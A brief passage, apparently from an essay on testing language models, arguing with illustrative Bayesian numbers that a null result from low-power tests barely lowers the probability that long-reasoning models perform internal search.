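For models that reason at length, the prior for some form of search should therefore be higher than for a single forward pass, and the power of the existing tests should be lower. With a prior of *p* = 0.5 and a power of *s* = 0.05, again only for illustration, a null finding lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.49.
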